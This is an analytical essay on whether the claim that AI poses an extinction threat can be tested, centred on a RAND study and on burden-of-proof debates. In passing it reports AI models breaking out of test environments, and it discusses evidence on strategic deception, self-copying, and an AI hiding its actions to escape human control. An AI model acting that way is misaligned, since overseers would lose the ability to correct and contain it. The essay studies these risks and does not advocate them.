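# Testing the Claim That No AI Scenario Is Conclusively an Extinction Threat

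## The hypothesis and why anyone tried to test it

In a report published in May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation set out to test the hypothesis that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to ..." They could neither confirm it nor cleanly refute it. RAND is an American non-profit research organisation that became known during the Cold War for studying how to prevent a nuclear catastrophe. Claims that AI could or could not cause human extinction are hard to test because the event has never happened, and nobody would be left to record it if it did.

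Vermeer, who proposed the project, was a sceptic. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an essay for general readers in Scientific American, he writes that pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him more real and tangible than death by AI. The intuition behind the hypothesis, he explains, is that "Humans are simply too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed across the planet" for an AI to kill them all with any tool at its disposal. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician also doubted that forecasters' percentages were much use to policymakers. They put these doubts aside and tried to work out in detail how an AI might kill everyone. One advantage of giving sceptics this job is that nobody can attribute their findings to pessimism. But sceptics may also stop looking too soon, so a worried reader has reason to ask how hard the team looked.

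The RAND researchers asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Had they shown that no AI could, motive would not have mattered to the question of extinction. If an AI could, someone would still have to work out whether any AI would want to, or whether any person would direct it to. Much of the public debate is about what AIs will want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a research institute in the field, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Their critics Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) summarize its thesis in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say the book argues that AIs trained in roughly today's way will have preferences very unlike human ones, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The RAND study can neither support nor undermine claims about what AIs will prefer.

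### The terms

Extinction means the death of every human being. A disease that killed 9,999 of every 10,000 people would not qualify, because some 800,000 people would survive. Vermeer's team used this strict definition, and he says in the Scientific American essay that they did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction.

The term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction, but also a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a permanent loss of human control over the future. Usage varies, even within RAND. In their assessment of global catastrophic risks, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), who include Lathrop and Moon, use "existential risk" only for human extinction and "global catastrophic risk" for anything that would set civilisation back worldwide.

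Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems. It could come before extinction, or last for centuries without leading to it. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in the journal *Science*, lists an irreversible loss of control as a separate danger from large-scale social harm and malicious use. Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), also distinguishes loss of control from extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly every mental task, if they build it without better alignment. He thinks that "most people could die" as a result, which is not a claim that everyone would.

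A scenario is a possible sequence of events that leads to some outcome, and the person offering it need not think it likely. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, another RAND team, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), chose eight geopolitical scenarios for the size of their consequences and said that these were not the most probable futures. A pathway is the causal route, such as a pandemic, by which a scenario reaches its outcome. A story in which a terrorist group uses a chatbot to design a virus and one in which an AI system orders the ingredients for itself are two scenarios with the same pathway.

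A null hypothesis is a claim that stands by default until the evidence against it passes a set standard. Before a football match, both captains assume the referee's coin is fair. One toss that lands heads wouldn't change their minds, but twenty heads in a row would. A dozen unremarkable tosses would leave the assumption in place without proving it. The RAND hypothesis had this role in Vermeer's project. The team let the reassuring claim stand by default and looked for a scenario that would refute it. They could have started from the opposite claim and asked for proof of safety, and people who fear AI often think they should have.

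### The warnings of 2023 and 2026

Official interest in such risks predates the RAND study. The US Congress passed a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, which led to the assessment by Willis and colleagues. Vermeer's essay suggests that he was provoked by a one-sentence statement that hundreds of prominent people, including AI researchers, signed in May 2023. The statement, as reproduced in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), makes "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no scenario, probability or argument. Vermeer's essay mistakenly dates the statement to 2024, but a published reply to it is dated 31 May 2023. He was not impressed by the statement, and follows the quotation with "Okay, guys" in the version of his essay published on the website Common Dreams, *Could AI Really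 Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025).

That early reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), grants that recent progress has perhaps raised the chance of some future system going rogue and wiping out humanity. But it argues that other risks from AI are as important and far more urgent, and that a "rogue human" with an AI's help is likely to do harm long before a rogue AI does. Brookings made much the same argument two years later. Someone can hold this view and still think the RAND hypothesis is false.

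The argument reached a far larger public in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, both leading AI companies, announced in a post that he was leaving Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as writing that the companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hubinger estimated the risk at more than 10% within the next decade and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The timing helped the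 warning spread, because both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within about a day.

A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, joined the discussion with a post saying that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)". The words in brackets widen the claim from extinction to a vaguer class of outcomes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, printed the sentence without them. Hubinger wrote of AI killing "all humans", so his figure bears directly on extinction, but he did not show how he had reached it. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called the figure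 "not unreasonable" on British television, but Hinton's agreement does not explain how the figure was derived.

Some people heard a sales pitch, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public and saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. That explanation fits Coxon poorly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had resigned two months before any of his equity vested and had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation. The charge also concerns only sincerity, and a sincere person can be wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a sensible distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), where he argues that Coxon is well placed to testify to what people at the two companies think, but that there is less reason to suppose those people have much expertise outside their technical field.

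### Unproven, unfalsifiable, not ruled out

Three common replies to warnings like these are different claims, though people often make them together and treat them as stronger and weaker versions of one objection.

Marcus makes the first, that the warning is unproven. Even if machines were superintelligent, were trying to take over and could not be unplugged, he says, somebody would still have to explain how motive and intelligence together lead to the complete annihilation of the species. He has never seen anyone from the worried camp do that with any sophistication. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. When CNN asked Coxon for the scenario that ends in extinction, he pointed to the recent hacking by an OpenAI model, and Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether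 that was all he had. Ball also says Hubinger's number seems "plucked out of thin air". Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a piece for a campaign group, is blunter: "Evidence to back up the claim? None."

This claim describes the current evidence, and new evidence could overturn it next month. It also doesn't imply that the warning is false. Marcus does call the warning false in his title, which requires separate reasons. One of his is that he does not believe machines are trying to take over the world now or will be soon. Newport also goes further than "unproven" in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, where he says he does not believe that agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can become superintelligent on their own. That is a positive claim about the limits of a technology, so Newport needs evidence for it, just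 as Hubinger needs evidence for his 10%.

The second reply is that the warning is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could count against it. Barnett and colleagues, who wrote after critics told them that their own work in AI would destroy the world, make this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about existing, weaker systems, and they say that the book supplies none. They concede that it would be unreasonable to demand to see an unfriendly superintelligence before believing in one. When a chatbot behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained it to do so and that its conduct reveals little about its goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this answer to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office, a suspicion that would fit any facts.

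Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also say that it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch AIs doing this. If so, the theory does make a prediction about present systems, and the evidence so far goes against it. The two complaints are consistent only if the problem is that the theory's defenders explain away each failure, and Barnett and colleagues do accuse them of something like that. But that is a fault in the defenders, and someone else might state the same theory in a form that evidence could refute. An unfalsifiable claim can also be true, even though no one can check it.

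The third reply is that nobody has ruled the danger out. RAND's researchers say of engineered pandemics that "we cannot rule out the possibility", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). In other words, there is too little evidence against the danger to exclude it. How much this tells us depends on how hard somebody tried to exclude it. It means next to nothing after five minutes' thought, which almost any remote possibility would survive, and more after a determined attempt, though even then it doesn't estimate how large the risk is.

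A claim can be unproven and not ruled out, yet still be testable. If a householder suspects a leak behind the bathroom wall, a plumber can open the wall and check. If the householder adds that the leak stops whenever anyone looks, the claim becomes unfalsifiable, because no inspection could ever rule it out. These problems need different remedies. An unproven claim needs evidence, and an unfalsifiable one needs rewording before evidence can count for or against it. A claim that has not been ruled out needs a better attempt at ruling it out, or a decision about how to act without one. Sceptics infer "safe" from "unproven", and worried people infer "likely" from "not ruled out", but neither inference is valid.

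To do better, an assessor first words the hypothesis so that evidence could count against it, and settles who has to prove what, and to what standard. She then chooses scenarios and checks them against physical limits. After that, she tries to estimate the probability of extinction and looks for evidence that would appear before any catastrophe. If the question is still open, she has to decide what to do in the meantime.

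## Wording the hypothesis so that something could count against it

The RAND hypothesis starts with "No scenario", which determines what kind of evidence could refute it. The standard explanation comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1959). In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he distinguishes claims about everything of a kind from claims that something of a kind exists, and shows that evidence bears on them in opposite ways.

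### Popper's asymmetry

"All swans are white" is a claim about every swan that has ever lived or ever will. One black swan refutes it, but a million white ones don't prove it, because the next might be black. One black swan proves the claim "There is a black swan somewhere", but no search can refute it, because the bird may be on the next lake or may not have hatched yet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns, where failing to see one in a particular place does not show that there are none elsewhere. Popper calls both kinds of claim "unilaterally decidable", meaning that evidence can settle each of them in only one direction.

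Popper points out that scientific laws, which are claims about everything of a kind, can be rewritten as denials that something exists. The law of conservation of energy becomes "There is no perpetual motion machine", and one working machine would refute it. The RAND hypothesis has this form. Its opposite, that there is some scenario in which AI kills everyone, has the same form as "There is a black swan somewhere". So the sceptic seems to hold the scientific position, and the worried person one that no evidence could refute.

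That advantage comes from the wording, though, and either side can have it. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a claim about every superintelligence that anyone builds, so a single one that left people alive would refute it. A sceptic who replies that there must be some safe way to build one is making a claim that no number of failures could refute.

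An existence claim also becomes refutable once someone limits it to a place and time. Popper's argument applies to claims without such limits, but "There is a black swan on this lake today" can be refuted by searching the lake today. Similarly, "AI will kill everyone by 2030" is refuted if anyone is alive in 2031. Coxon and Marks both wrote "could" instead, and survival would not refute "AI could kill everyone by 2030", because it would show only that AI didn't.

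Detail helps in a similar way. Popper's example is hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. From the bare claim that such an element existed, chemists did not know what to look for, and their searches failed until the physicist Niels Bohr worked out several of its properties from his theory. A detailed scenario can likewise give people something specific to check in the claim that "AI could kill everyone", because someone who specifies a pathogen's lethality or a tonnage of gas can turn out to be wrong about it.

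### What "conclusively" does

In Popper's account, a law is refuted when people accept a report of an actual event that the law rules out. A scenario is only a description, so it can't refute a law in this way, just as a drawing of a black swan can't refute "All swans are white." The RAND hypothesis therefore needs a standard for telling scenarios that count against it from ones that anybody could make up, and the word "conclusively" supplies it.

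A conclusive threat is one that somebody has shown, beyond reasonable doubt, to be sufficient for extinction. A plausible threat only has to contradict nothing known and come with a reason for each step. With the word "conclusively", the hypothesis looks refutable but is irrefutable in practice, because the only fully conclusive instance of AI causing extinction would be the extinction itself, which would leave nobody to observe it. With "plausibly" instead, the hypothesis fails almost at once, since Vermeer himself calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

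The word "threat" is also ambiguous. A loaded gun on a kitchen table is conclusively a threat, even if it never goes off. Likewise, "conclusively an extinction threat" could mean "certainly able to cause extinction" rather than "certain to cause it", and physics and engineering could then settle a good part of the question. Vermeer seems to intend this weaker meaning, because he writes that proving the hypothesis wrong would mean only that AI "might" pose a real extinction risk. Under the stronger meaning, proving it wrong would show that AI would kill everyone.

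The verdicts that The Sociable quotes from the RAND report apply different standards. On nuclear war, the researchers found no "plausible" way for an AI to cause extinction. On pathogens, they could not determine whether the risk was "likely". They called malicious geoengineering, in which someone deliberately heats the planet with gases, "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but acknowledged that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental. Only the geoengineering verdict comes close to the wording of the hypothesis, and the researchers were more certain about the threat from the gases than about AI's role.

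A rule from a neighbouring field could prevent this kind of drift. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. It requires developers who conclude from low scores that a model falls below some risk threshold to state which scores would have led them to the opposite conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation before the test, in public or with a credible third party. Popper similarly thought a theory could be severely tested only if it was definite enough that nobody could quietly add new assumptions along the way. An assessor of extinction scenarios could write down, before looking at any, what a scenario must contain to count as a refutation, and would then have to decide whether each one refutes the hypothesis instead of calling it a "potential falsification".

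### The same claim at four strengths

"Conclusively" is too strict a standard for judging whether a scenario is an extinction threat, and "plausibly" is too weak, but there are usable standards between them. The claim that AI threatens extinction consists of several claims of increasing strength, and different evidence would refute each.

| Strength | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | A named physical process could kill every human being. | A sound calculation in which some people survive the process at full scale |
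| Achievable | An AI with a stated list of capabilities could start that process and see it through. | A necessary step at which such an AI would fail, even with everything on the list |
| Coming | Someone is likely to build such an AI by a stated date. | The date passing without one, or strong evidence beforehand that a listed capability is out of reach |
| Likely | AI will probably cause extinction by a stated date, with a number attached to "probably". | Refutation of a weaker claim for every serious pathway, or good evidence that safeguards would hold |

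Refuting a claim in the table also refutes the claims below it. If a process would leave survivors however an AI used it, nobody needs to ask whether an AI could start it. Evidence for a claim doesn't extend to the claims below it in the same way. Showing that a gas could make the Earth uninhabitable, for example, doesn't show that an AI could use it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in a pathway does not automatically support the rest. Vermeer's "might" belongs in the upper half of the table, so a complete refutation of the RAND hypothesis would establish that extinction is possible and achievable, but not whether anyone is likely to build the AI in question.

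A claim that human extinction is possible has to name the process that would cause it. "Some physical process or other could kill everyone" is as hard to refute as "there is a black swan somewhere", because an assessor who had ruled out nuclear war and pandemics would still have to rule out processes nobody had thought of. If the claim names a process, the argument depends on quantities that people can measure or calculate.

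The claim that an AI could cause human extinction can be tested only with a list of what the AI would need. Without one, a defender can answer each obstacle by imagining a cleverer AI, which reduces the claim to the truism that an AI able to do anything could cause extinction. Vermeer's team listed four requirements: the objective of causing extinction, control over the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support. The team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail, which makes them necessary. But the claim requires them to be sufficient, and an AI with all four might still fail to reach the last isolated communities.

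Including the objective on the list is also contentious, since the researchers had set aside the question of whether an AI would try to cause extinction. Others deny that an AI would need such an objective. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines an argument in which an AI pursuing a different goal takes the environment apart for resources, and people die because they depended on it. An assessor who keeps the objective on the list is testing a claim about deliberate extermination and learns little about extinction as a side effect.

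The most systematic evidence on what AI systems can already do comes from Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control, including strategic deception, persuasion and the ability to copy itself. They rated six of the eight "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence for the property exists but has serious flaws. The rating is not a probability and does not mean "unlikely". Two studies of self-copying had conflicting results, and the evidence on situational awareness, an AI's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was slightly more against than for. The studies cover models only up to mid-2025, which are well behind the current ones, and they concern loss of control rather than extinction. The review therefore neither supports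 nor refutes the claim that someone is likely to build an AI with everything on Vermeer's list.

The claim that extinction is likely is the hardest to refute by waiting. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, roughly Hubinger's figure, and another puts it at 0.1%. An onlooker finds them equally credible, and ten years later everyone is still alive. Because the first forecaster gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%, the onlooker's confidence in the first should drop only from 50% to about 47%. Extinction would have strongly favored the first forecaster, but no onlooker would be left to observe it.

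### Why significance testing does not carry over

The RAND hypothesis serves as a null hypothesis, but it differs from one in a statistical test, where the rules fix how often the test will go wrong. Suppose a coin is called biased if either side comes up at least fifteen times in twenty tosses. A fair coin will be called biased about 4% of the time, which is the rate of false alarms. A coin that lands heads three times in four will be called biased about 62% of the time, which is the test's power against a bias of that size. Against a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, the power is only about 6%. A coin that passes may very well have a bias this small, because the test would nearly always miss it.

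None of these quantities exists for the RAND study. The researchers had no sample, because human extinction has never happened. They chose their three scenarios because people commonly regard them as existential risks, and did not draw them at random from all the ways an AI might kill everyone.

The rate of false alarms is also unknown. To measure how often a team like Vermeer's declares a harmless scenario deadly, someone would have to give it scenarios whose true answers were already known. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own ratings: checking their method would take an independent standard for the true plausibility of loss of control, and none exists. They instead tested how much the results would change if the raters were stricter or more generous. Under strict scoring, five of the eight properties drop to "speculative", their label for evidence too poor or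 too conflicting to use. Under generous scoring, strategic deception and agency (the ability to plan and act independently) rise to "highly plausible". This test measures how much the results depend on the judge, but all the judges could still be wrong in the same way.

The most serious gap is that nobody knows the study's power, which is the chance that three researchers working through three scenarios would find a route to extinction if one existed. Failing to reject a null hypothesis does not establish it, even when the test's power is known. People who want to establish that an effect is negligible use a different procedure, equivalence testing. When the power is unknown, failure to reject is even weaker evidence for the null hypothesis, though a thorough search that finds nothing is still some evidence.

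### Three meanings of "untestable"

When people call the extinction claim untestable, they may mean that it can never be tested, that no test is available yet, or that the test would cost too much.

The claim "Among all possible AIs there is one that would kill everyone" is untestable in principle because no finite search could refute it. The RAND hypothesis, on its strictest reading, is also untestable because no one would survive to observe its refutation.

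Other claims are untestable only for now. One is that an AI could keep power stations and data centres running without people, which Vermeer lists as a requirement. As robots improve, an engineer could keep people out of a single data centre and measure how long the machines keep it running. This trial would harm no one, and its result could refute the claim for the machines available at the time.

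Some other claims are testable, but people shouldn't test them. The direct way to find out whether a superintelligence would kill everyone is to build one and release it. Kovarik and colleagues write that the extinction hypothesis is "one that we should not test empirically" unless we are already confident that it is false. They add that even indirect experiments usually require someone to build powerful AI, which raises the risk if there is one. Uuk and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale. None of the 19 studies scored high on realism, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that any responsible study of the most dangerous properties could, because a realistic experiment would be dangerous. They call this a ceiling on feasible evidence. Because of this limit, a lack of convincing demonstrations is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

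Extinction cannot be the endpoint of a controlled experiment, so Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring the separate steps that bear on whether it would happen. Researchers can estimate how often overseers detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often an intervention then works, and how often essential services recover from a given disruption. Each estimate needs a defined set of tasks, a period of observation and a criterion of success. The method is weakest at the last step, from local disruption to global disruption. An assessor can learn rather little about a world in which every grid has failed at once from a town that gets its electricity back within a week, and Sienicki and Sienicki concede that recovery rates from local incidents do not directly give the rate for a civilisation.

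### Does being unfalsifiable count against a claim?

The investor Marc Andreessen thinks untestability counts heavily against the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence. According to the reconstruction in *Why They Disagree* (2025), he reasons that the fear is unfounded because claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, not science, and extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also charges that the fear contradicts itself, because it requires an AI able to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug in its code could derail it. A contradiction would refute the fear without any experiment, but there is none here, because an AI can be very good at reaching a goal that its makers specified badly. His argument therefore rests on the charge of untestability, which at most shows that the claim lies outside science, not that it is false.

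Vojtech Kovarik, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his co-authors argue that a real danger of this kind could escape every test now available. They examine the deliberately extreme hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction, but take no position on whether it is true. The word "virtually" makes the hypothesis somewhat harder to refute, as "conclusively" does in the RAND hypothesis, because one harmless goal would not be enough to refute it. They set experiments aside as too dangerous and ask whether theorists could settle the matter with a mathematical model.

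They start with a simpler dispute. Alice says her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it points at where the Moon is now and the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still would show the rocket landing safely, but it would be useless for judging Bob's argument, because a useful model has to include what the argument is about.

To be useful for testing the argument for extinction, a model must include an outcome that represents everyone's death. It must let the AI dismantle almost any part of its surroundings. It can't treat "human" or "harm" as already defined, because part of the argument is that people cannot specify such things exactly. It must also give the AI at least one realistic way around restrictions, such as persuading other agents or copying itself. A boat-racing video game fails because none of its outcomes represents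 human extinction. The real world meets every requirement, but no team of experts could work out an AI's best strategy there and prove that it was the best. Each requirement makes a model harder to solve, so the models that theorists can solve are likely to leave out something the argument depends on. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger even if it is real.

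A claim can be true even if no one can test it. On the usual picture of the far future, the expansion of the universe will carry distant galaxies out of sight, and astronomers some hundred billion years from now will see only their own. If one of them proposes that there are billions of others, she will be right, but her colleagues will have no way to check. Kovarik and colleagues don't claim that AI risk will always be untestable in this way. They wrote about the methods of 2024 and think researchers might still make progress by splitting the question into parts that simpler models can handle.

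It is also inconsistent to fault only one side for being untestable. If no available observation could refute the claim that AI will cause extinction, then none could confirm that AI won't cause extinction.

The better reply to Kovarik is that untestability should limit confidence. Evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. If every observation anyone can make is equally likely either way, this ratio is always one and the odds never change. Anyone who is 99% sure that such a claim is true, or 99% sure that it is false, got there by argument alone. Barnett and colleagues complain that particular theories of doom make no predictions, and where they are right about a theory, that is a reason to be less confident in it.

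*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) takes the objection further by contrasting observable harms, which can be demonstrated and falsified by ordinary standards, with existential risk, which it treats as closer to ideology than to science. Its examples of observable harms include four firms' control of 90% of computing power and more than 300 million jobs at risk. Anyone with the right records can check the first figure, but "at risk" makes the second a forecast, so the paper's observable harms include something speculative. John Norton, a philosopher who works on how evidence supports theories, objects in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* that falsifiability replaces a complicated question about evidence with one quick test that divides proposals into the worthy and the unworthy. An essay on falsification in Scientific American adds that scientists reach their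 shared judgements on the preponderance of evidence, not on one or a few results.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research that describes AI misbehaviour in human terms, separates the question of how sure people should be from whether they should act. It accepts that people may have to act on preliminary evidence when missing a real catastrophe would be far worse than a false alarm, and it notes that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. But it asks researchers to match each conclusion to the level of evidence behind it, and to downgrade the conclusion when the evidence falls short.

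## Deciding who must prove what, and how firmly

The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence, and it falls on whichever side loses if nobody supplies any. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence has to be. Under the RAND hypothesis, the burden falls on those worried about extinction, and the standard is close to certainty. When evidence is this scarce, such choices can determine the conclusion before anyone has examined a scenario. If Vermeer's team had started from "AI is an extinction threat" and required conclusive proof of safety to reject it, the same findings would not have been enough to do so.

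### Making the worried prove it

In a June 2023 essay for his investment firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen complains about how people who fear AI argue. He says they insist that everyone take precautions because sceptics like him cannot rule out a catastrophe, and that for some of them these precautions include military strikes on data centres. When he asks how anyone would know that the danger was getting close, he says the usual answer is "You can't prove it won't happen!" That answer could be used against any new technology. If every invention had to wait until its makers had ruled out every catastrophe, electricity would have been held back, and Andreessen expects AI to do at least as much good.

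Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof comes from a podcast interview. For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break such interviews into premises and mark the unstated ones. Andreessen's argument depends on the unstated premise that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim. To reach even odds, someone who puts the odds of a claim at one to a thousand needs evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who starts at one to four needs evidence that is only four times more likely. So the demand is sound, but people can work out how much proof to ask for only after they have decided how improbable the claim is.

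The forum post *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* makes the opposite assumption. It derives AI ruin from five supposed axioms, including that AI only ever gets better and that nobody knows how to align it, and concludes that safety is the extraordinary claim. One commenter replied that everybody thinks their own conclusion follows naturally from the evidence, so by this test nobody would ever consider their own claim extraordinary. The same objection applies to Andreessen, who also makes positive claims that need support, such as that AI has no goals because it isn't alive and will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a chess program can beat people who are trying to win, even though it isn't alive.

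Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make an argument about the burden of proof that doesn't depend on how improbable extinction seems. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing models for anyone to download owes the people who would have used them a reason they could accept, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a forecaster's guess is such a reason. On their view, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction, so if someone proposed restrictive policies because the risk was low, the low estimates would need the same scrutiny. Spending public money on defences doesn't restrict anyone in this way, as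 they point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), so it needs less justification than a licensing scheme.

They have since turned this into a sliding scale. According to *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a measure needs a stronger justification if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people other than those who would do the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these conditions it meets, the stronger the justification must be. An executive order freezing all AI development would meet all three, whereas a law requiring laboratories to screen orders for synthetic DNA would meet at most one or two.

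The principle is harder to apply when the risk falls on everybody. People who would die in a catastrophe might reasonably reject the belief that AI is safe enough, and nobody asked for their agreement either. Leaving developers alone is neutral only if exposing people to danger doesn't count as limiting their freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but a reader commented under the essay that they can't be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor's later advice partly answers the objection, since they prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. But they admit that some choices don't allow this. For example, making powerful models widely available may help society withstand ordinary misuse but also make a superintelligence harder to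 contain.

### Making the builders prove it

The best-known attempt to put the burden of proof on developers is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon among the first signatories. More than 70,000 people have now signed. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Developers would bear the burden because the ban would stay in place if nobody supplied evidence.

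Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, signed the statement and plays down its demands. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as saying that it is not a ban in the usual sense and merely requires "adequate safety measures". The wording is stricter than that because it requires consensus, which gives objectors something close to a veto. A regulator, by contrast, can find a reactor's safety measures adequate while some physicists still object. The statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be, or what chance of disaster would still count as "safely". Narayanan and Kapoor think experts are unlikely to reach consensus on AI risk, because the two camps start from different worldviews that evidence probably won't reconcile. If so, developers might never meet the condition, however good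 their systems were. Public buy-in is a separate matter, because it shows consent to a risk but doesn't measure how large the risk is.

One good reason to put the burden of proof on AI developers is that they have the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, takes this argument from Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests, in which he argued that whoever creates a threat of irreversible damage may hold most of the facts about it. AI companies can test models that no outsider has seen. If outsiders had to prove the danger, a company could win by withholding what it knows. The argument is weaker where the companies don't know either, and no developer can yet fully explain why its models behave as they do. A supporter of the statement would answer that this ignorance is a reason not to build.

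The other reason is that developers take the risk on behalf of people who haven't agreed to it. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell compares the race between companies to "Russian roulette", though players of that game risk their own lives. In a statement on US senator Chuck Schumer's website, Russell says the onus should be on developers to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. Several heads of AI companies also say the chance of extinction is significant, which is a reason to ask them for evidence, though their statements aren't much evidence about the size of the risk.

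### Refusing a default

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician in Gothenburg, thinks neither side should win by default. He coined the word "vulgopopperianism" for a habit he noticed in people who know some Popper and are fond of the swan example. Whenever they meet two competing hypotheses, they find some asymmetry that puts all or nearly all of the burden of proof on the one they dislike. They then take their preferred hypothesis for granted until somebody conclusively proves the other.

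Häggström's example, from the late 2010s, is whether human technology could reach superintelligence by 2100. Two of his colleagues argued that it could not. They treated their view like "All swans are white", as a claim that stands until someone refutes it, in this case by building a superintelligence. They dismissed arguments that one might be feasible as showing "mere logical possibility". Häggström imagines an opponent who says that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a reason, such as a mathematical proof that no method short of blind search could ever find a superintelligence. Until someone shows that such an obstacle exists, the opponent says, everyone should assume that superintelligence is within reach. This argument has the same form as the colleagues' but reaches the opposite conclusion.

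One of the colleagues compared worrying about AI to worrying that the particle collider at CERN would make a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström replied that physicists had investigated the black hole and found strong arguments that the probability was small, while nobody had done that for AI. People may ignore the black hole because of that work, but a lack of proof that the collider was dangerous would not have justified ignoring it. The RAND study attempted comparable work on AI but did not produce comparable reassurance. Its hypothesis demands a conclusive threat, which puts the burden of proof on those who claim there is a danger, as Häggström warns against. But Vermeer's team avoided the error by not treating the hypothesis as confirmed.

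Two hypotheses can carry equal burdens of proof without being equally probable. Nobody has to think a comet is as likely to hit Gothenburg on Tuesday as not. Häggström's symmetry also concerns belief, which a person can suspend indefinitely, but a government must either allow a company to train its next model or forbid it. Whichever rule is in force while the experts argue is a default. So Häggström can be right about the science without settling the dispute between Andreessen and the signatories.

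### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

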